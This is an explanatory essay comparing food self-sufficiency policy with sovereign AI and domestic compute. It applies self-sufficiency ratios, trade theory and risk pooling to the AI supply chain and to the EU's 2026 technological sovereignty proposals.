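# National self-sufficiency in food and in AI: what food security policy says about sovereign AI and domestic compute

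## What self-sufficiency means for food and for AI

National self-sufficiency is the extent to which a country produces what it uses. For more than a century, governments have disagreed over whether a country should grow its own food or buy it from whoever grows it most cheaply. Many now face a similar choice about the chips, data centres and trained models needed for artificial intelligence.

Events in 2026 made both choices more pressing. In June the United States government ordered Anthropic, a leading American AI company, to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, according to *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* (Martin, 2026). The government lifted the order 18 days later. In Europe, wars in Ukraine and Iran, a wave of cyberattacks and warnings about extreme weather have pushed countries to build up their food supplies, according to *For Europe,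 food security becomes national security* (Tellyn, 2026). The World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026) counts over 60 countries with a national AI strategy, but only "a handful" that have so far paid for their own computing capacity.

### Measuring self-sufficiency in food

Food security differs from food self-sufficiency because it doesn't depend on where food is grown. A country has food security when its people have reliable access to enough nutritious food. The usual definition, from the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO), has four dimensions. Availability means that the country has enough food, whether from harvests, stocks or imports. Access means that people can reach and afford it. Use covers nutrition, including a varied diet, clean water and safe cooking. Stability means that the other three hold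 over time, even through droughts and price spikes.

*Food self-sufficiency* (Clapp 2017) says that growing more food at home mainly affects availability, and that analysts disagree about whether it helps or harms stability. In its comparison of countries around 2007–2011, self-sufficiency was only loosely linked to hunger. Japan and South Korea produced less than 85% of the food they used and had hunger rates below 5%, while Thailand and Vietnam produced more than 115% of theirs and had hunger rates between 5% and 15%. Much of the difference is due to access, because a rich country can keep importing food when world prices jump, while a national surplus does little for a family that can't afford to eat. Haiti, Liberia and Yemen combined low production with hunger rates above 25%, so low self-sufficiency is not a sign of food security either.

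A good harvest also doesn't protect food once it is in the shops. In a scene that illustrates Tellyn's article, a supermarket in Sjöbo, Sweden, had to throw away its frozen goods in November 2026 after hackers raised the temperature in the freezers to 50°C.

The standard measure is the self-sufficiency ratio, which expresses domestic production as a percentage of domestic supply:

self-sufficiency ratio = production × 100 / (production + imports − exports)

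Suppose a country grows 80 tonnes of wheat, imports 30 and exports 10. Its supply is 80 + 30 − 10 = 100 tonnes, and its ratio is 80%. For a single uniform crop the figure has a plain meaning: if all trade stopped, the country would have 80% of its usual wheat. (The simple formula leaves out grain in storage; some analysts add a term for it.)

Statisticians can calculate the self-sufficiency ratio in tonnes, calories or money. The FAO advises caution about a single ratio for all food, because a surplus of one product can hide a shortage of another. For example, a country that exports palm oil and imports all its bread could still have a ratio of 100%.

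Japan is the standard example. In 2007–2011 it grew about 92% of its rice, by Clapp's calculation from FAO data, but its self-sufficiency ratio for all calories was only around 40%, down from about 80% in 1960. An official who fears a shortage of rice, the national staple, will quote the rice figure, while one who fears a blockade of all imports will quote the calorie figure.

How many countries count as self-sufficient in food depends on the measure. One study that Clapp cites found that 83% of countries had a self-sufficiency ratio at or below 100 in 2005–2009. Another defines self-sufficiency as producing 2,500 kilocalories of food per person per day, and found that about a quarter of the world's people lived in self-sufficient countries between 1965 and 2005. The two figures are not directly comparable because the first is a share of countries and the second is a share of people.

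### The layers of AI supply

AI reaches its users through a long chain of suppliers, which the industry calls the stack. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, divides the stack into five layers in *AI Is a 5-Layer Cake* (Huang, 2026). *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides it into 14 layers, which contain 137 separate elements. Six layers are enough to follow the policy debate.

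Minerals and energy are the bottom layer of the AI supply chain. They include the raw materials of chips, including the helium on Liu and Turobov's list, and the electricity that data centres use. The next layer is the equipment for making chips, which has the fewest suppliers in the chain. The most advanced chips require lithography machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and according to *Sovereign AI in 2025* (Dale, 2025), only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, supplied them in mid-2025.

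Chips and memory form the third layer. Often one company designs a chip and another makes it. Nvidia had around 80% of the world market for AI processors when Dale wrote, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes its processors. In China, Huawei designs chips and SMIC manufactures them. Memory chips hold the data that the processors work on.

Data centres, the fourth layer, house the chips used for training, which builds a model, and inference, which runs the finished model for users. By Dale's figures, three American companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, together held 65% of the global cloud market in 2024. Models are the fifth layer. The most capable ones at a given time are called frontier models, and companies usually sell access to these while keeping the models on their own servers. The makers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough compute can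 keep a copy and run it. The top layer is applications, such as chatbots, coding tools and hospital software.

Hardly any country holds all six. Dale thinks China is arguably the only one that does on a strict reading, because it has domestic firms at every layer, though some of them trail the best foreign firms. The United States has no maker of complete lithography machines, but it has influence over ASML, which depends on American technology and, under American pressure, does not sell its most advanced machines to China. Dale counts that influence as sovereignty in practice. In *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) judge that self-sufficiency across the whole stack is structurally out of reach for almost every other country.

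Government plans seldom extend far down the chain. In a review of 117 policy documents that Liu and Turobov draw on, four of 137 elements account for about a third of all references: public subsidy, standards bodies, rules on where data is stored, and national datasets. A third of the elements are never mentioned.

### A ratio for compute

The food formula is easy to apply to compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. Production is the computing done in data centres inside the country, imports are what its residents rent from data centres abroad, and exports are what local data centres sell to foreigners. A country that does 70 units of computing at home in a year, rents 30 abroad and exports none has a self-sufficiency ratio of 70 × 100 / (70 + 30 − 0) = 70%.

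If foreign cloud companies own the data centres behind 45 of those 70 units, and all the chips came from Taiwan, how self-sufficient the country is depends on what counts as domestic.

| What counts as domestic | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Computing in data centres on home soil | 70% |
| Computing in data centres on home soil that domestic firms own | 25% |
| Computing on chips made at home | 0% |

Real countries show the same split. In Liu and Turobov's data, companies headquartered in Switzerland supply nine elements of the AI chain, but only one element is produced there. Vietnamese companies supply one element, but four are produced in Vietnam, including the assembly and testing of chips. Which country ranks higher therefore depends on whether one counts by company or by territory. Liu and Turobov stress that neither a company's headquarters nor the location of production establishes on its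 own that the government controls anything.

The hosting figure in the top row is the easiest of the three to raise, because a country can buy hosting capacity. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, found 25 countries where Nvidia had led or supported the building of "AI factories", ready-made data centres full of its own chips. Each one raises the host country's hosting figure but leaves the third figure unchanged. Ownership also matters. Microsoft and Amazon sell "sovereign" cloud services in Europe and have promised to contest in court any order to suspend them. Meinhardt and colleagues see this promise as an implicit admission that those services remain within reach of American law.

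The table overstates the risk of relying on imported chips in one respect, because a chip runs for years while wheat is gone once someone has eaten it. A country with a chip ratio of zero that lost its supplier tomorrow would keep the computing it already had but could not expand or replace it. That loss would be serious, but its effects would build more slowly than those of a food shortage.

A compute ratio would also not have shown who was exposed in June 2026. The American order barred people from particular models on the basis of nationality, so a country with all its data centres at home would still have lost those models. A single ratio for all computing, like one for all foods, can also hide differences within the total. It would not show, for example, that a country runs all its inference at home but rents all its training abroad. A ratio for each layer and each kind of use tells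 a government more than one for "AI". In *AI and sovereignty* (2026), the economist Tera Allas reaches a similar view by considering cost, and says the useful question is in which parts of the stack, and for which uses, sovereignty is worth paying for.

### Self-sufficiency, autarky, sovereignty and security

Self-sufficiency is a matter of degree, and a country can be highly self-sufficient while trading heavily. Canada produces more than 115% of the food it uses and still imports some. Governments that adopt self-sufficiency as a goal usually set a numerical target. China Focus' *Seed Technology Engrained in China’s Food Security Policy* describes China's 1996 target of growing at least 95% of the grain it consumes.

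Autarky is the extreme case, in which a country does not trade a good at all, and it barely exists. North Korea comes closest in food, but it still imports some and accepts food aid. Clapp complains that critics of self-sufficiency tend to attack autarky, which almost nobody proposes, instead of addressing the real choice of how far to move along a scale between closed borders and open trade. Tanner and colleagues likewise define AI sovereignty as a spectrum of strategies and explicitly rule out "literal autarky".

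Sovereignty concerns who decides. In farming, the word is associated with the food sovereignty movement, which La Via Campesina, an organisation of small producers, has promoted since the 1990s. The movement says countries and communities have a right to shape their own food policies. It prefers home-grown food but does not reject all trade.

Sovereign AI has no such settled meaning. Dale defines it as the ability to develop AI on domestic infrastructure, with local data and talent and without dependence on foreign platforms, which is essentially self-sufficiency. Meinhardt and colleagues define it as a state's capacity to make independent decisions about AI, which a state can have while buying much of its equipment abroad. In *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness*, Belli (2026) also treats it as a strategic capacity. Governments apply the term to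 anything from local data storage to a complete domestic supply chain. Most of these uses involve a state's ability to control the AI it depends on.

Some of the confusion about what sovereignty means is older than AI. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) borrows four senses of the word from the political scientist Stephen Krasner and finds all of them in AI policy. A state may want to control what crosses its borders, for example by keeping data in the country, to have effective authority at home, to exclude outside powers from its affairs, or to be recognized by other states as an equal. South Korea's case for its own language models is partly about excluding outside powers. OpenAI's GPT-4 had described ownership of the Dokdo islets as disputed with Japan, contrary to the Korean government's position. A Korean model that ran entirely on imported chips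 could still give the government's position, so a country can gain this kind of sovereignty without making any of its own chips.

People usually want the other three for the sake of security. Japan has food security while growing about 40% of its calories. If the food definition carries over, a country has AI security when its people and institutions have reliable access to AI good enough for their needs, wherever it runs. The four dimensions of food security also apply to AI, though imperfectly. After the June 2026 order, the models were still available, since they existed and worked, but the order took away access to them. A country with ample compute but few people who know how to apply it has a problem of use, which more chips will not solve.

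### Where the comparison comes from

Asian governments were comparing chips with food before sovereign AI became a slogan. In June 2021 Japan's economy ministry called semiconductors the "rice of industry" in its national chip strategy. RealClearWorld's *Japan's Plans for Semiconductor Industry* (2021) quotes the phrase in Japanese and reads it as an appeal to national survival mixed with pride in Japanese rice. The Japan Times (2025) takes it to mean that industry cannot do without chips. JEITA, Japan's electronics trade association, extended the phrase in its strategy paper *国際競争力強化を実現するための半導体戦略* (2022), saying that chips had also become the rice of the state and of society. South Korea's then president, Yoon Suk-yeol, used the original phrase in September 2022 and added that "our survival depends on it", as Baek reported in *President Yoon*.

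Rice is the one staple that Japan grows almost entirely for itself, so the phrase suggests domestic production as well as necessity. The ministry's wording, however, claims only that chips are essential and irreplaceable.

Tang Renjian, then China's agriculture minister, made the comparison in the other direction, using chips to describe food. According to China's State Council, in January 2021 he called seeds the "chip" of agriculture and promised technological breakthroughs in seeds and a larger national seed bank. Caixin's *Agriculture Minister Adds to China's Growing Chorus of Concern for Food Security* (2021) gives the rest of his argument: "Chinese grains must be grown from Chinese seeds." Tang was concerned with the inputs that a harvest depends on, which a simple production ratio leaves out for both wheat and compute.

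Huang has done more than anyone to spread the idea of sovereign AI, and news reports also credit him with the comparison to food, but his own words are more equivocal. TweakTown's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* quotes him in Dubai in February 2024 contrasting AI with food, when he said that the new industrial revolution was about the production "not of energy, not of food" but of intelligence. He drew a closer parallel in Mumbai that October, but attributed it to India's prime minister, Narendra Modi. In The Singju Post's transcript, Huang recalls explaining to Modi why every nation needs AI infrastructure, and Modi replying that India should not "export flour to import bread". Storyboard18's *My version of NVIDIA is ‘Vidya’* also reports that Huang credited Modi.

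Huang's flour and bread remark is an argument about profit more than about hunger. A country that sells raw data cheaply and buys back finished AI gives up the most valuable step of production, as does one that sells flour and buys bread. The remark doesn't address the risk that a supplier might stop selling. Huang also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, since Nvidia would supply most of the hardware. Sovereign AI brings in about $30 billion, or 14% of the company's revenue, according to Meinhardt and colleagues.

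Yew and colleagues compare AI to oil rather than food, likening today's sellers of sovereign AI to the American and British companies that ran oil production in the Middle East for much of the twentieth century. They concede that oil lies only where geology put it, while companies present AI as something that can be "grown" in every country. AI is closer to wheat in this respect, because most governments could have more of either at home if they were willing to pay, though the cost varies enormously from one country to the next.

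## The case for producing at home

Governments have usually defended growing food at home on grounds of national security. A country that feeds itself has less to fear from war or bad harvests abroad, and other governments are less able to pressure it. In a 2001 speech that Clapp quotes, George W. Bush told an audience of future American farmers that a country that could not grow enough food for its people would be "subject to international pressure" and "a nation at risk".

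### How food self-sufficiency lost favour and regained it

In the 1960s and 1970s, both rich and poor countries accepted this reasoning. The European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU, made self-sufficiency an explicit goal of its Common Agricultural Policy. Food prices rose steeply between 1973 and 1975, and governments at the 1974 World Food Conference resolved that developing countries should strive for the "maximum possible degree of self-sufficiency in basic foods". The resolution called this the fundamental approach to their food problem, while allowing that each country should act according to its own conditions.

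That consensus ended in the 1980s. Farm prices stayed low for most of the next two decades, which made relying on imports seem safe, and governments were moving towards free trade more broadly. From 1986 to 1994 they negotiated an agreement to open up farm trade, which took effect with the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1995. In Africa, economic reform programmes encouraged governments to specialise in export crops such as coffee and cotton. Clapp cites an estimate that the continent's self-sufficiency ratio fell from 100% in 1961 to 80% in 2007. China, India and South Korea kept their self-sufficiency goals and drew heavy criticism for it.

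The price crisis of 2007–08, which export bans made worse, revived the older view. At least 13 governments, including those of France, India, Egypt and the Philippines, made self-sufficiency a priority. Many developing countries were also frustrated with the WTO, where they had spent years asking for the right to shield their farmers from surges of cheap, subsidised imports.

Throughout, opinion followed recent prices more than it followed any settled account of when home production makes sense. Clapp tries to provide one.

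### Six conditions, applied to compute

Clapp describes six conditions under which a country may benefit from producing more of its own food: widespread hunger, volatile export earnings, unused natural capacity, a staple that few suppliers control, a population large enough to move world prices, and a risk of war or political disruption. Two of these conditions also apply to compute, two apply in a changed form, and two mostly do not apply.

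The cases for producing food and AI at home match most closely on supplier concentration. In Clapp's data, five countries supplied 85% of the world's exports of milled rice, so trouble in any one of them could raise prices everywhere. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports an estimate by the research firm Epoch AI that the United States and China together control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. The rice figure is a share of exports, while the AI figure is a share of all capacity, including what Americans and Chinese use themselves. If anything, that difference makes other countries' position worse. Rice is a risky import partly because producers sell only a small part of the world's harvest abroad, so a modest disruption can remove much of what is for sale.

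Clapp is also concerned about countries that buy nearly everything from one place, such as the seven African countries that got over 96% of their imported rice from Thailand in 2009. Europe is in a similar position in cloud computing, where three American companies hold over 70% of its market, according to the European Commission's policy paper *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Does Europe Really Have a Plan for Tech Sovereignty?* counts 3,609 agreements for AI or cloud technology between EU member states and Microsoft, Amazon or Google, worth €10.8 billion. More than two-thirds of these are with Microsoft, while major Chinese companies have 144 agreements.

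Political disruption is a risk for AI as well as for food, and the American order of June 2026 made it hard to dismiss as hypothetical. A government can withdraw a model by giving an order to one company, whereas a food embargo has to stop ships. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, said after the order that Europe could not keep building on access that a foreign government can switch off overnight. For Clapp, how much a country should invest against a cut-off depends on how likely it is, so the risk doesn't justify unlimited spending on food or AI.

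In food production, unused capacity means land, water and soil. One study that Clapp cites found that 66 countries don't have enough of these to feed themselves, while others, such as Guinea, Mali and Sudan, have enough but still import food. The nearest equivalent for data centres is cheap electricity, and a country with a surplus of it has a good reason to host more computing. Europe lacks this advantage, and the European Commission says high and rising energy costs are making the region's cloud and AI industries less competitive.

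The capacity to produce chips and models consists mainly of skill and capital, which take a country years to build up. Europe has some of both. It leads the world in machines for making chips, and its first Chips Act led to about €80 billion in announced investment, but it still makes only around 10% of the world's semiconductors. A farmer can sow an unused field next spring, but a country with good engineers and no advanced chip factory is many years from producing its first advanced chips.

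Volatile export earnings also matter for AI, though differently than for food. Clapp gives the example of Venezuela, where a fall in oil prices led to severe food shortages in 2015–16 because the country could no longer pay for its usual imports. A country in that position might also be unable to pay a foreign cloud bill. Building its own data centre would help to some extent, since the chips would keep working when export earnings fell, but the country would need a large sum of foreign currency at the start and again whenever it replaced the chips. The countries with the most unstable earnings are often the least able to find that money. In Clapp's figures, 39 of the world's least developed countries relied on commodities for more than 60% of their export revenue.

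The condition about large populations mostly does not hold for AI. When China allowed more imports of soy for animal feed, world soy prices rose, so a large country that grows its own staples protects other importers as well as itself. Building data centres at home does not protect other importers in this way, because the chips come from the same few factories wherever the data centres are. The EU plans "AI gigafactories", each with computing power equal to at least 75,000 advanced AI processors. These will increase world demand for chips unless Europeans would otherwise have rented the same computing power abroad, in which case demand will stay the same. Only new chip factories would ease the shortage for other countries.

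### What a country loses when it loses AI

Hunger gives the case for producing food at home much of its moral force. People need a roughly constant amount of food, and in many developing countries the poor spend most of their income on it. Clapp quotes the economist Ha-Joon Chang's warning that even a year or two of eating less than the minimum may do serious and irreversible harm. Nobody has a minimum daily requirement of AI, so the argument for producing it at home has to identify a different kind of harm.

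Reactions to the June order suggest what that account might include. Nolan reports that the British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5, one of the two models. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's minister for AI, spoke about war, saying that the most capable models, in drones, counter-drone systems and cyber security, now separate winners from losers. Both politicians gave these warnings in the first days of the crisis, and neither quantified the harm.

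How much a user loses when a model is withdrawn depends on which other models are still available. A hospital that has to replace the best model with a slightly weaker one loses only the difference in performance. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, told Nolan that if American models lead others by only a few percentage points, closing the gap may not justify the cost of an all-out race. Her point is persuasive for office work and most research, but less so for cyber security, where a defender with a slightly weaker model may lose to an attacker with a better one.

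Losing a cloud service would be worse than losing a model, because many organisations use cloud services to store their records and run their ordinary software. A hospital that lost its chatbot could carry on as it did a few years ago, but if it also lost its patient records, it would be much closer to the kind of emergency food planners prepare for.

Another argument for home production is that dependence becomes harder and more expensive to undo the longer a country waits. The European Commission argues that this happens in computing because, once a few platforms become large enough, their advantages in cost and data reinforce themselves. This argument concerns industrial development more than emergencies, and food policy has a version of it. Clapp suggests that a country might use temporary tariffs or guaranteed prices to build up its farms, then open its markets once they can compete.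 Such protection has to end at some point, which is easier to plan for a crop whose methods are well known than for an industry whose leaders keep advancing.

### Europe's programme

The EU's Technological Sovereignty Package is the fullest attempt to turn this case into policy. The Commission published it on 3 June 2026, just over a week before the American order. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said that Europe "cannot afford to depend on others" for the technologies that keep its hospitals and energy grids running.

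The package defines technological sovereignty as the ability to develop, control and scale critical technologies while spreading purchases among more suppliers. The European Commission says this "does not mean isolation, protectionism, or tech decoupling", but it wants progress towards a full European technology stack. In food policy terms, that means a higher self-sufficiency ratio at every layer.

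Chips Act 2.0 is one of two proposed laws that the EU would mainly rely on. It would try to create both factories to make European chips and customers for them, partly by encouraging public bodies to buy chips developed in the EU. Its most ambitious project is a foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs) for the advanced chips used in AI. The European Commission thinks pilot production could begin between 2030 and 2033, so the foundry would not protect against a supply cut-off in the next few years.

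The other law, the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), is meant to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. Member states would designate zones where operators get permits faster, and selected European frontier AI projects would receive computing time. Public bodies would also have to consider who controls the cloud services they buy.

The Commission puts the investment needs at €120 billion for chips, €200 billion for data centres by 2036, €100 billion for cloud and AI projects, and €2 billion for open-source software. These add up to the €422 billion quoted in news reports. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) points out that the sums are mostly targets for raising money, with public funds meant to attract private investors. The Commission says most of the money for data centres would be private.

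The cloud rules have caused the most argument. They sort services into four levels by how well the services resist foreign control. Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share* reports the Commission's estimate of how many public-sector uses need each level, and Jones Day's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026) explains what the two strictest levels require.

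| Level | Who can qualify | Estimated share of public-sector uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Most providers, generally including the big American cloud companies | 70% |
| 2 | Non-European companies too, if they can show that no foreign state interferes | 20% |
| 3 | Companies under EU ownership and control, or from countries that the Commission recognises | 9% |
| 4 | European companies only, with full control over their software supply chain | 1% |

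Critics add the bottom two rows together and object that only about 10% of cloud contracts would be subject to a strong sovereignty standard. But the estimate is of uses, which may vary widely in size, rather than contracts, and it is based on discussions with only three public authorities. The real share would depend on each member state's risk assessments.

Ten per cent could be enough if the protected computing covered the services a state can't do without, such as emergency management. Governments that care about food self-sufficiency usually take a similar approach and concentrate on a few staples. The choice of services matters more than the percentage, and here the proposal fits badly with von der Leyen's case for it, because many energy companies, banks and hospitals are private. WSGR Data Advisor's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud*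 (2026) explains that private operators in such sectors could apply similar criteria but would not have to for now. In TechRepublic's *EU Unveils 'Sovereignty Package' to Break Reliance on US, Chinese Tech*, Christophe Grudler, a French centrist in the European Parliament, calls the proposal "too permissive" because foreign companies could still serve highly sensitive sectors.

Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, judges that the rules are more likely to preserve the status quo than to help a European alternative grow. The Commission's own numbers partly support this view. It wants European providers to hold 30% of the European market for cloud and AI computing by 2035, double their present share, but Agence Europe reports that the Commission's most optimistic scenario reaches only 17%. The target looks out of reach if that scenario includes the effects of the new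 law, and if it doesn't, the law would have to deliver nearly all of the increase.

The European Parliament's November briefing, *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), reports that several European organisations support the proposed act, while others, mostly from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory. Parliament and the member states can still amend the proposal.

### Law, language and self-rule

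Some arguments for producing at home, including one about legal oversight, would hold even if no supplier ever cut anyone off. The European Commission's *Questions and answers on the Technological Sovereignty Package* argues that regulators can do their job only if they can inspect the systems they oversee and intervene when necessary, which is harder when those systems run abroad or under foreign law. Moving the servers to Europe solves only part of the problem, because the US Cloud Act can compel American companies to hand over data held on their services.

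Language gives small countries another reason to produce AI at home. A company that sells its models worldwide has more to gain from improving their English than their Estonian, so Estonian speakers depend on its goodwill. South Korea's complaint about the Dokdo islets was similar. This is a good argument for national datasets, and perhaps for a national model, but not for domestic chips.

Bargaining power, by contrast, can justify effort at any layer. A country with a tolerable alternative at home can refuse a supplier's terms, even if it rarely uses that alternative. The European Commission speaks of building "strategic counterweights" and adds in its questions and answers that whoever builds the infrastructure also shapes the technical standards. Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist who founded the Eurostack Industry Initiative, called the Commission's package "very feeble" and said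 that the Commission had weakened its plans for buying European under pressure from Washington. If she is right, Europe's dependence has already made it harder to reduce that dependence.

The food sovereignty movement makes a comparable claim to self-rule. Its supporters have campaigned to get the "WTO out of agriculture", and by the time Clapp wrote, at least seven countries, including Bolivia, Mali and Nepal, had adopted the idea in national policy. Cheap and reliable imports don't satisfy people who want to decide for themselves what their country grows. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of AI research, made a similar argument about AI when he told Fortune that sovereignty is "a question of democracy" and of a world order in which no country can use technology to dominate the rest.

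Food sovereignty is meant to give control to communities as well as states, while the European package would mostly move control from foreign companies to European governments and companies. A village clinic may have no more influence over a large French AI company than over an American one. The Open Source Strategy, which accounts for €2 billion of the €422 billion, is the part of the package closest to the food sovereignty movement's ideas. Anyone may inspect, change and share open-source software, and firms with fewer than 50 employees make nearly half of Europe's contributions to it.

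## The case for relying on trade

Mainstream economists have criticised food self-sufficiency for most of the past century. They argue that a country that buys some of its food abroad is usually richer than one that grows all its own, because each country can concentrate on what it does relatively well. They also think trade makes the food supply safer, because harvests rarely fail everywhere at once. Both arguments apply to AI, but the safety argument is weaker there.

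### Comparative advantage

The argument about wealth rests on comparative advantage, the principle that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. In a simple example, two countries, Alta and Bora, have 100 workers each. In a year, a worker in Alta can produce 10 tonnes of wheat or 10 units of computing, while a worker in Bora can produce 4 tonnes of wheat or 1 unit of computing. Alta is better at both, but it gives up only 1 tonne of wheat for each unit of computing it produces, while Bora gives up 4.

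Suppose each country at first supplies itself and divides its workers equally between wheat and computing. When they start to trade, Bora puts all its workers into wheat and grows 400 tonnes. Alta moves 15 workers from wheat to computing and produces 350 tonnes of wheat and 650 units of computing. Bora buys 80 units of computing from Alta for 160 tonnes of wheat, or 2 tonnes per unit.

| | Wheat (tonnes) | Computing (units) |
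|---|---|---|
| Alta, self-sufficient | 500 | 500 |
| Alta, trading | 510 | 570 |
| Bora, self-sufficient | 200 | 50 |
| Bora, trading | 240 | 80 |

With the same 200 workers, both countries now have more of both goods. Any price between 1 and 4 tonnes per unit would leave both better off, but Bora gains less as the price approaches 4, and a seller with few rivals can push the price up. The example also treats each country's skills as fixed. Ha-Joon Chang, whom Clapp quotes, objects that specialisation makes sense in the long run only after a country has reached a certain level of development.

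Economies of scale make the case for trade stronger for AI models than for wheat. Feeding another million people takes more land, whereas a company can train a model once and then serve users in any country for the cost of running it. A second country that trains an equivalent model pays the whole training cost again. Tanner and colleagues say that economies of scale affect most of the key inputs to AI, and warn that national programmes may duplicate one another's investments. The drawback is that economies of scale also leave the world with few sellers.

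### Pooling of risk

The argument that trade makes food supplies safer is statistical. Suppose a country's harvest averages 100 tonnes with a standard deviation (a measure of its typical swing) of 20 tonnes, so its variance is 20² = 400. If two such countries have harvests that vary independently and share them equally through trade, each receives the average of the two. The variance of that average is (400 + 400) / 4 = 200, so the standard deviation falls to about 14 tonnes. With ten countries, it falls to about 6 tonnes.

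The benefit shrinks if harvests tend to fail together. For *n* countries whose harvests have a correlation of *r* with one another:

variance = 400 × (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) / *n*

With a correlation of 0.5, ten countries still face a typical swing of about 15 tonnes, and adding more countries cannot bring it below 14. With a correlation of 1, trade gives no protection.

Colonial India offers some of the best evidence that pooling food supplies through trade saves lives. Adam Smith argued that drought would rarely cause famine in rice-growing countries if governments allowed free trade. Gandhi thought that easier transport made famines more frequent, because people sold their grain to whichever market paid most. Burgess and Donaldson (2009), in *Can Openness Mitigate the Effects of Weather Shocks?*, tested the two views on Indian districts between 1875 and 1919, when famines killed an estimated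 15 to 30 million people. They scored each district every year from 0 (no shortage) to 3 (severe famine) and compared the effect of poor rains before and after a railway arrived. Before the railway, poor rains sharply increased the risk of famine. Afterwards the effect almost disappeared, even when they allowed for other gradual improvements over the period.

The study supports Smith more than Gandhi, but it has limits. Railways also carried workers and famine relief, so trade in grain may not account for all of the benefit. The famines never affected the whole of British India at once, and pooling works best when shortages are local. The districts in the study were also all under British rule, so no foreign government could stop grain from leaving a district with a surplus.

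*Diversification Through Trade* (Caselli, Koren and colleagues, 2019) models 25 economies using data from 1972 to 2007. It estimates that falling trade costs made national incomes 36% less volatile on average than they would have been if trade barriers had stayed at their early-1970s level. Trade also made countries specialise, which increased volatility in just over half of them, but the stabilising effect of having many trading partners was on average eight times as large. The model assumes that a buyer can replace a failed supplier within a year, which is plausible for most goods and for many uses of AI models, but not for the most advanced chips.

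Pooling also works less well when a few suppliers dominate. If a country buys in unequal shares from suppliers that fail independently, the variance of its supply is proportional to the sum of the squared shares. Dividing 1 by that sum gives the number of equal suppliers that would offer the same protection. The table applies this to the export shares that Clapp reports for three crops and to the estimated shares of the world's AI computing capacity that each country hosts. Those AI shares are about 75% for the United States, 15% for China and 10% for everyone else, according to *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Tony Blair Institute, which advises governments.

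| Good | Largest supplier's share | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat exports | 23% (United States) | 8 to 11 |
| Rice exports | 36% (Thailand) | about 5 |
| Maize exports | 53% (United States) | about 3 |
| AI computing capacity | 75% (United States) | fewer than 2 |

The comparison is rough because it again measures exports against total capacity. Still, a country that rents computing on the world market gets much less protection from pooling than one that buys wheat there.

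The calculation also assumes that suppliers keep selling in bad years. Suppose a country that used to grow 100 tonnes now grows 60 and imports 40. If exporters stop selling, it is left with 60 tonnes, as little as a closed country would have after a harvest two standard deviations below average. If harvests follow a bell curve, one that bad happens roughly once in 44 years. Trade makes such deep shortages rarer only if exporters cut the country off completely less often than that. Exporters do sometimes hold back supply, as they did with the export bans of 2007–08.

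### Four risks of producing at home

Critics of food self-sufficiency, as Clapp reports them, warn of four risks, and each has a counterpart in AI.

One argument for trade is that home output is volatile. The Financial Times warned in 2008 that for Africa, with its variable and largely rain-fed harvests, attempting self-sufficiency was "a recipe for regular famine". A government that backs a single national AI champion takes a similar gamble, because the company may go bankrupt or its models may fall behind. Tanner and colleagues caution that domestic systems may not match foreign ones in performance, resilience or security, and that the investment may be underused. If users can still buy from abroad, a failed champion mostly wastes public money, but if the government has required hospitals to use the champion's models, patients suffer too.

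Critics also say that protecting home producers makes production less efficient and food more expensive. The World Bank said in 2012 that banning imports in good years and restricting exports in lean ones "rarely work and can exacerbate food insecurity". In AI, requiring companies to rent more expensive domestic compute would lead them to use less compute. Clapp replies that critics confuse the goal with the means, because they mostly object to trade restrictions rather than to growing more food. A government could subsidise domestic data centres without raising prices for users, but taxpayers would bear the cost. Many poor countries can't afford such subsidies, so some use tariffs instead.

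Trade barriers also take income away from exporters, such as farmers in developing countries that do better by growing cotton and buying food with the proceeds. In AI, the exporters most at risk are the makers of chips and chip-making equipment, which need large markets to recover their research costs. Nvidia is losing Chinese customers because the United States restricts what it can sell to them and China is promoting Huawei's chips as a replacement. Europe is also exposed because ASML, its strongest company in the AI supply chain, depends on foreign buyers. The risk is much smaller for countries that export nothing to the AI industry.

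Finally, the 66 countries that lack the land, water and soil to feed themselves will need imports whatever their policies. Pascal Lamy, then head of the WTO, said in 2008 that if Egypt aimed for self-sufficiency in farming, it would soon need "more than one River Nile". Data centres need large amounts of electricity, and water for cooling, so a dry country that rents computing abroad saves water, much as Egypt does by importing wheat. Singapore already meets part of its demand for computing from data centres across the border in Johor, Malaysia.

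Song and colleagues report that only 32 countries host data centres built for AI, and cite a Goldman Sachs estimate that about 60% of the extra power that data centres need will have to come from new generating capacity. Skilled people are also scarce, and many leave for countries with better pay and more compute. These limits are easier to change than Egypt's water supply, because a government can build power stations and train engineers, though not quickly.

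### Using AI and owning it

Song and colleagues go further and argue that most countries lose more by failing to use AI than by failing to build it. In their view, economic and public value comes from applications rather than models. A tax office can gain far more from a foreign model that helps it catch fraud than from a national model it never uses. Training a national model also takes money and engineers that could otherwise help put AI to use. In the foreword, former British prime minister Tony Blair calls failing to access and apply the best systems "one of the greatest threats to sovereignty today".

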